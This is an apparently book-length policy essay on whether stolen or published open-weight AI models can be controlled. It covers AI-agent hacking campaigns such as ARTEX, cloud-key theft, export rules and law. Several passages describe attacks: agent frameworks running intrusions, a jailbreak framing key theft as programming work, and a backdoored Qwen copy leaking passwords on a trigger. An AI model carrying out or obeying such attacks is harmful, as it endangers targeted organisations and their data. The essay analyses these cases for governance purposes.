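The most prominent reports of attackers using a model with published weights came in autumn 2026. CrowdStrike, an American security company, investigated a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group used a program called ARTEX to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies, and American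 defence and semiconductor firms.

ARTEX is software that connects a language model to hacking tools, keeps a shared record of its findings, and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. Vapor Panda ran it mostly on a DeepSeek model, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at important points.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, less than 5% of the targets. Its wider count is about 140, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), but this includes intrusions for which CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence in its evidence. The increase in speed is clearer, as ARTEX sometimes sent more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person typing them usually manages up to 40.

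This was misuse rather than loss of control, since the agents were doing what their operator wanted. A researcher at Google's threat intelligence group said there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Somebody might have been able to take the model away from the attackers.

Who could have stopped the hacking group from using the DeepSeek model depends on where the model was running. DeepSeek or a commercial host could have closed the group's accounts if the requests went through its servers, but not if the group ran a downloaded copy on its own machines. The group may have run its own copy to lower its costs, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*, but investigators have not established that it did. People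 who cite the campaign as a danger of open weights are assuming that it did. If the model was running on DeepSeek's servers, DeepSeek had full control over the service and failed to stop the group in time.

We have better evidence that ARTEX itself was hard to recall. Its developer took the public code down on 8 October after reports of abuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days later. Copies and a commercial edition continued to circulate, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Model weights are much larger files, but people can keep and share them in the same way.

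A smaller campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America may be a clearer case of attackers running their own model. Kaspersky, another security company, found that the attackers used a different open-source tool, CyberStrikeAI. Help Net Security reports that the language model ran on the attackers' own command server and sent instructions to a simple program on the victim's machine. After installing that program, the attackers took three to four days to take over the network's administrator accounts. If the model did run on the attackers' server, stopping it would have meant finding and disconnecting the server.

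### Attackers who borrow someone else's model

An attacker can use a model through a stranger's copy or account instead of getting their own. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, the operators of one attack tool sent the decoy their full instructions, believing a real model would carry them out.

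The operators instructed the model to search for vulnerable systems, steal passwords and databases, and install cryptocurrency-mining programs. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions included a jailbreak that presented the theft of secret keys as ordinary programming work. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so Symantec learned what the operators wanted but not how well a real model would have performed.

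The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were attempts to find AI services, try stolen keys or read configuration files, so the total measures how many people and programs were looking for models to use without permission, rather than the number of attacks that used AI.

A company can disconnect an open-weight model that someone has left exposed on its server, but it first has to notice that a stranger is using the model. The provider of a closed model can cancel a stolen key, although the thief's requests will appear to come from a legitimate customer.

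Access to hosted models is a significant target for theft. SiliconANGLE, reporting on CrowdStrike's research, describes a May 2026 campaign in which an attacker used a stolen identity to become an administrator of a company's cloud account, then filled in the form required for access to the provider's models. Amazon found ARTEX users running a similar scheme on a larger scale. They charged their model use to stolen keys and used the models to search for more keys. At least some ARTEX users therefore depended on services that a provider could have cut off.

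### How many holders can run the largest models

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights need

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

of memory. The published file is slightly larger, at about 1.56 terabytes. Servers for running such models usually contain eight AI chips, and the memory on each chip determines whether one server is enough.

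| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Memory in eight chips | Room for 1.4 TB? | Room for the published file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | No | No |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1.13 TB | No | No |
| B200 | 180 GB | 1.44 TB | Barely | No |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2.3 TB | Yes | Yes |

A single recent server can therefore hold Kimi K3, with some memory left for the text it is processing. Mozilla's configuration uses at least 64 chips, but serving many customers quickly takes far more hardware than running the model for one person. A user willing to wait could also keep the weights in ordinary server memory, which is cheaper but much slower.

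The number of possible holders depends on how long they want to run the model. Assuming each chip costs $5 an hour, eight chips cost $960 a day, or about $350,000 a year. Almost any business and many individuals could afford a day, which is long enough for misuse that takes only a few conversations. Tens of thousands of organisations could probably afford a year, which costs about as much as employing a few engineers. Running 10,000 copies for a year would take 80,000 chips and cost about $3.5 billion, which perhaps a few dozen companies and governments could pay. These are rough guesses that leave out the skill needed to set up the model.

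Attackers don't think every model they can afford is worth the money. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, had recorded no attack that used Kimi K3 when it discussed its findings in August, and its researchers believed the model was too expensive for hackers to run. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, they found that hackers preferred DeepSeek because it was cheap and rarely refused. A state-backed group could surely afford $960 a day, so a more likely explanation is that a smaller model was good enough. If so, the hardware needed for Kimi K3 doesn't prevent the attacks people are carrying out now.

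Download counts are a poor measure of how many people or companies hold a copy of a model. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. That count can overstate the number of holders, because a company's systems may download the same file every time they start. Some people also download a model and never run it. The count can also be too low, since one person can download the file and pass it to a thousand others.

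Two models with the same number of downloads could also differ in how many people can run them on their own hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters needs about 60 gigabytes and fits on a single H100. Most people who downloaded Kimi K3 could store the file on a large disk but would have to rent a server to use it. They hold the weights, but the server's owner could still shut down the copy running there.

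### Whether a closed model would have made a difference

Attackers use closed models too. According to NDTV, a company that sells hacking software took messages in an attack on a Western think tank and asked ChatGPT to help decrypt them. Another group used Claude Code to move around inside the systems of a Taiwanese technology company. ARTEX can connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as DeepSeek.

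Closed models probably make such attacks harder. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said Western models are highly sought after but take much more effort to misuse because their guardrails are stricter. But the provider of a closed model can choose weak guardrails, and the strength of the guardrails may matter as much to an attacker as whether the weights are public.

Some of the harm would have happened without an AI model. Vapor Panda has been active since at least 2021, and in October it relied on familiar techniques. The model let it attack more organisations at once, but nobody knows how many of the 200 the group would have attacked anyway.

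A Chinese-speaking hacker connected a DeepSeek model to an agent program and told it to find and attack vulnerable systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*, the agent's own attempts to break in failed, and the hacker manually carried out the attack that extracted data. The hacker did not fully compromise any intended target. Counting this as an AI attack would be accurate but would exaggerate what the AI achieved.

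The number of known cases also depends on who looks for them. A provider can search its own records for misuse of a closed model. Outside researchers usually learn of attacks with downloaded models when a victim notices or the attackers make a mistake. As a hypothetical example, if providers found half of the misuse of closed models and researchers found one in 20 attacks with downloaded models, ten reports of each would represent 20 cases with closed models and 200 with downloaded ones. Nobody has measured the real detection rates.

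The growth in reports is just as hard to interpret. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. Attackers may have become much more active, but investigators had also learned what to look for, and ARTEX often leaves its own name in files and accounts. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it is well placed to observe them but also has a reason to publicise them. Its counts also don't show how many attacks defenders prevented with similar models.

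If DeepSeek had published no weights and had banned Vapor Panda at the first sign of abuse, the group would have lost its cheapest option and perhaps some time. It could then have connected ARTEX to another company's model, used a stolen key, or run a different, already published model on a rented server. Every suitable provider and host would have had to refuse the group to keep it from using AI models.

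## Attempts to constrain the people who hold copies

To use an AI model, a group like Vapor Panda needs a developer that will publish a suitable one, a site to download it from, and computers to run it on. Keeping models away from the group requires controlling at least one of these, and in 2026 governments and companies tried to control all three. Legislators have also placed duties on people who alter or deploy a model. Most of these measures work best against large companies, which have a known address and a lot to lose. Defences such as software patches protect the target instead, so they work even if nobody knows who the attacker is.

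### The decision to release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer make one decision that affects every later copy. Tse and colleagues advise developers to sort their models into three zones before publication. Developers can release green models in full, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should withhold red ones until they have re-evaluated them. Tse and colleagues also want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower capability level than hosted ones, because the developer cannot ban accounts or add filters later. If a model moves into the red zone after publication, they can only recommend that other people respond.

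Z.AI, which helped write this advice, took a similar approach with GLM-5.3. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then gave other customers hosted access, and published the weights last. But the advice is voluntary, and a competitor can publish its own weights while the developers who follow the advice wait.

A government can forbid companies to publish model weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from doing so. He inferred that officials had not seen the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He thought cyber threats to Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubted that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people.

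On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. Under the draft, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a company would need a licence to export a model's weights if any of these were true:

- Training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
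- The model ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No published Chinese model was thought to have passed the first threshold by 20 October, and only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second. Developers could avoid the second threshold by building smaller models that perform as well as larger ones, as Z.ai claims to have done with GLM-5.4. The ranking test would be harder to avoid, because the draft names no ranking body and a high place on one narrow measure might be enough. Reports differ on whether these tests would apply only to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or social stability. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) includes that condition, but ChinaTalk's report does not.

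China's draft export controls have broad exceptions for technology that is already public and for access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The commerce ministry has also promised automatic licences for open-source AI development. Such exports could go ahead once the company had registered them, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* in the state-run Global Times. If publishing weights qualifies, Beijing would learn of each large release in advance but would not normally prevent it. An interim registration duty took effect immediately. According to ChinaTalk, a question on the form about exports without a contract may refer to open releases.

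The draft is stricter about hacking. Ding and Anderson report that it would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. A developer that wants to keep publishing weights therefore has a reason to make its model worse at hacking. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

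The draft probably contributed to these decisions but wasn't the only cause. Z.AI had staged the release of GLM-5.3 two months earlier, and Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers have to rent. How long the reduced hacking ability lasts depends on whether developers left hacking material out of the training data or only taught the model to refuse. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't a complete solution.

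ChinaTalk points out that the exemption for public technology also creates a perverse incentive for a company close to finishing a very large model to publish it before the rules become final.

The American government cannot license Chinese releases, so it tests the models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The tests help American agencies and companies prepare, but a bad result has no automatic consequence for the developer.

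The penalties that American officials have discussed mostly concern intellectual property rather than how dangerous a model is. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", and there is pressure to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "open source is not open season on American IP". Sanctions on that basis could apply to a harmless model distilled from Claude but not to a dangerous one built independently. The strongest American restriction on named models so far, the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, applied to closed models whose developer could switch them off.

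### Download sites

Most people get open-weight models from a few sites, such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese platform ModelScope. A site can remove a model, ask users to identify themselves, or limit a file to approved accounts. According to Tse and colleagues, sites like these and the companies that deploy models are the main places where anyone can still apply such controls after release.

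These controls bind people who want convenience or need to show that they obtained a model legally, but they do little against someone determined. If a site turns away 99% of dishonest applicants, the remaining 1% can share the file elsewhere, as somebody did with LLaMA. Restrictions on how people may use the original also often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. If Congress made American sites liable for hosting Chinese models, ModelScope could still offer the same files.

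Sites can do more for careful holders, who want to know that nobody has tampered with their copy. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA to check a model's cryptographic signature, which confirms that the file is the one its developer published. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, which output a project's passwords and keys when it encountered a trigger. A firm running such a copy could monitor it and switch it off at will without knowing that someone else had influence over it. A signature check would reveal that the file had changed, unless the developer had planted the backdoor itself.

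### Computing providers and chip exports

A company that rents out computers can check who its customers are, limit how much they use, and disconnect them. For several years, American export rules left this largely to the companies. An October 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, but did not expressly mention renting out computing power. Chinese companies therefore seemed free to use rented chips in countries such as Malaysia, even though they could not lawfully buy those chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts.

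*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule in force since 19 November, restricts remote access to advanced chips. The bureau, which runs American export controls, wants to stop Chinese companies, and those from other countries of concern, from training advanced models on American chips.

Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to such a company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this applies anywhere in the world. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

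989 × 16 = 15,824 units per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

A data centre that installed its chips years ago still needs permission to rent this much computing power to a Chinese company. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier must resolve that warning sign before shipping. Using a middleman doesn't avoid the rule, which also covers customers that train or provide models for a restricted company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

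This threshold is low for training a leading model and very high for running one. The largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 calculations to train, by an estimate that ChinaTalk cites. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, training one in 90 days would take about 6,400 chips. The table compares this with other tasks, assuming chips of roughly H100 speed. (The figure of 16 for Kimi K3 assumes H200s, which are as fast as H100s.)

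| Task | Chips | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Run gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 0.1% |
| Repeat O'Brien and colleagues' largest fine-tuning attack | 2 | 0.3% |
| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 16 | 2% |
| Serve Kimi K3 to many customers in Mozilla's configuration | 64 | 8% |
| Train one of the largest Chinese models in 90 days | 6,400 | 8 times |
| Run 10,000 separate copies of Kimi K3 | 160,000 | Over 200 times |

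A Chinese company could still rent 750 chips for training, but the same run would take about two years, and the model would be out of date by then. Someone who wants one altered copy of Kimi K3 for a cyberattack needs only a fiftieth of the threshold. This fits Shlegeris and Greenblatt's argument that computing limits protect people from harms that need scale. The limits give a cloud company no reason to ask what a customer is doing with one server.

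The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work, so a company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres without triggering it. Training a model this way would be awkward because the chips normally need to exchange results constantly, but running many copies of a finished model would work well. The rule may therefore restrict training more than mass use.

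Moonshot has reportedly dropped a US$150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four South-east Asian countries, according to The Business Times. These changes, and the delays that Moonshot and Z.ai expect, are early signs that the rule is having an effect. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain licences. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials will consider each application individually, so the rule's effect will depend largely on how many they approve.

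A court might also find that the bureau has exceeded its powers. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service its export rules did not cover, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Policy could also change again. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for some direct chip exports to China.

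According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule also removed a January 2025 rule that the American government had never enforced. The earlier rule would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that it excluded published weights. American export policy now relies mainly on limiting hardware.

### Legal duties on developers and holders

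The European Union's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The largest Chinese models, at 2 × 10^25, are above this threshold. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights, whether or not they publish the weights.

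The European Commission can fine a developer and ask it to withdraw or recall a model. This could end a hosted model's service in Europe. If the model's weights have been published, it could end official downloads and put pressure on commercial hosts, but private copies would keep running.

According to Tse and colleagues, someone who alters a model can take on a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested testing whether the alteration used more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. This test is sensible for a company that builds a major new product on somebody else's model, but it misses nearly everyone who removes a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues' largest attack used roughly 0.05% as much text as the original training. An attacker would have to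 do 600 times as much training to count as a new provider.

The Act also places duties on organisations that deploy AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, but not on people who use it for personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist with a downloaded model therefore has few obligations under the Act, although other laws still apply if the hobbyist harms someone.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of certain models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations. Open-source developers objected that nobody could shut down a copy on a stranger's computer, and legislators limited the duty to training runs, models and derivatives that the developer controlled. The developer of Heron, the hypothetical model whose stolen copies kept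 running through a shutdown drill, would have met this requirement because it did not control those copies.

Another part of SB 1047 did cover copies held by other people. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the models the customer was running. This would have let someone other than the developer shut down a model, but only for customers far larger than the criminals and spies who attacked organisations in autumn 2026.

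SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety practices, including how they protect unreleased weights, and to report critical safety incidents. It does not impose a shutdown duty. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of its developer or its user, so it covers failures of control in a user's hands, but the duties fall on the developer. A theft of weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury, so it would not count if a state quietly copied a model and used it for research.

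New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 treated stolen or escaped weights as a reportable incident if they showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it mainly requires safety plans and incident reports, and it provides no way to stop copies that a developer does not control.

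These state laws also don't cover the models people are most likely to download. SB 53 uses the same threshold as China's draft, 10^26 calculations, and ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached it by October, including the DeepSeek models that attackers preferred.

Companies that run an open model can voluntarily take over many of the developer's former duties. The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance recommends input filters, output checks, access limits, rate limits and human oversight. A firm that does all of this can monitor, restrict and switch off its own copy, much as a developer can with a hosted model. This makes the firm less likely to lose control of its copy, but has no effect on copies run by other firms.

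### Objections to restricting holders

In the United States, a law against publishing weights might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models are models of expression and have a claim to be "pure speech". If so, a restriction would have to pass strict scrutiny, meaning the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

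Rozenshtein's distinction seems right for a file of several hundred billion numbers that nobody can read. But researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and they publish altered weights as results, so a court might protect some releases as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks the answer is unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. In American law, such protections usually include a short deadline for the decision and prompt review by a court. They would add little to a regulator's work if most decisions were easy, and would make it harder to delay a release indefinitely for political reasons.

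The Cato Institute argues that restricting open models currently poses a greater risk, to innovation and liberty, than the models themselves do. Truth on the Market's essay replies to Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who argued that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. The essay argues that free substitutes do little damage if customers keep paying for the best closed models, and that customers who switch have decided the extra quality isn't worth the price.

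This is a good answer to Ball, whose employer would benefit from less competition, but a poor one to someone worried about cyberattacks or engineered pandemics, because the victims are not the customers who chose the cheaper model. Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. For a published model, they would need measures that take effect before release or keep working after it, such as filtering the training data and testing what a skilled attacker could do with the weights.

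The most practical objection is that one country's ban does not bind anyone else. An article in Just Security warns that ending American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would push users towards Chinese models. According to another Just Security article, export controls would destroy open access by forcing developers to check every user's identity, and would do little about misuse at home.

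The effect of a ban on open releases depends on how far behind the next-best supplier is. As a made-up example, suppose the best Chinese open model is six months behind the closed frontier and the best open model from any other country is 14 months behind. If China stopped all releases, the lag would eventually grow to 14 months. If every other country stopped instead, the lag would stay at six months. Chinese companies did publish the leading open models of 2026, so the objection that other countries would keep releasing models is strong against an American ban and much weaker against a Chinese one. Even a Chinese ban would only delay the spread of a capability.

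Toh and Jain propose an alternative to both a ban and unrestricted release, in which regulators assign models to three tiers. Anyone could download small models for learning, researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable, without receiving the weights. The plan would preserve most everyday benefits of open models. But its highest tier has the same problem as a ban, because a developer in any country outside the system could publish a comparable model.

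### Preparing during the lag

If open models reach a dangerous capability four to eight months after closed ones, defenders have that long to use the closed models first. Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and given it to selected organisations for defensive security work. Z.AI alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights.

A head start is useful only if people finish the repairs. Suppose defenders use a closed model to find a software flaw, release a patch a month later, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it every two months. If an open model can find the same flaw after four months, about 35% of the machines are still exposed. If it takes eight months, about 9% are. Doubling the lag therefore cuts the number of exposed machines by three-quarters, and faster installation would do the same without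 restricting open models.

The organisations that most need help may be the last to get it. Selected large companies can test their own systems with Mythos Preview, while a school or small hospital has to wait for its suppliers to release patches and for somebody to install them. The campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America suggests that attackers know this. Giving more defenders access would protect more of these organisations, but it would also create more accounts that criminals could steal.

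Preparing for biological attacks takes longer. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is probably the quickest step, but it works well only if nearly all suppliers take part, because a buyer refused by one company can try another. A government that waits for the first dangerous closed model before starting on slower defences, such as vaccine factories, will not finish before open models catch up.

Tse and colleagues argue that the decision to publish a model should depend partly on a society's resilience, because the same model can be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a poorly prepared one. This is reasonable within one country, but a published model can be downloaded anywhere. A developer following the principle would have to consider the least prepared places its model could affect, and may know little about the hospitals or networks there.

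The constraints differ most in how they affect a holder who is willing to break the law. In the table, "hostile state" means a state with its own datacentres and intelligence service.

| Constraint | Large company | Small firm | Criminal group | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer does not publish | Can rent access or build its own model | Can rent access if the developer agrees | Has to steal access or use an older open model | Can try to steal the weights or build its own model |
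| Download sites remove or restrict the file | Usually complies | Usually complies | Finds another copy | Finds another copy |
| Computing providers check customers | Strong limit unless it owns the hardware | Strong limit if it rents | Can use stolen accounts or a small server | Little effect |
| November 2026 chip rule | Slows training and mass use if its headquarters are in China or another listed country | Usually below the threshold | Below the threshold | Slows training but leaves enough chips for many attacks |
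| Duties on modifiers and deployers | Strong limit where it does business | Applies in sensitive uses, but misses most small alterations | Ignores them and risks arrest | Ignores them |
| Patches, DNA screening and outbreak detection | Limit the damage from its mistakes | Limit the damage from its mistakes | Strong protection if people install them in time | Partial protection, since it can develop new attacks and make its own materials |
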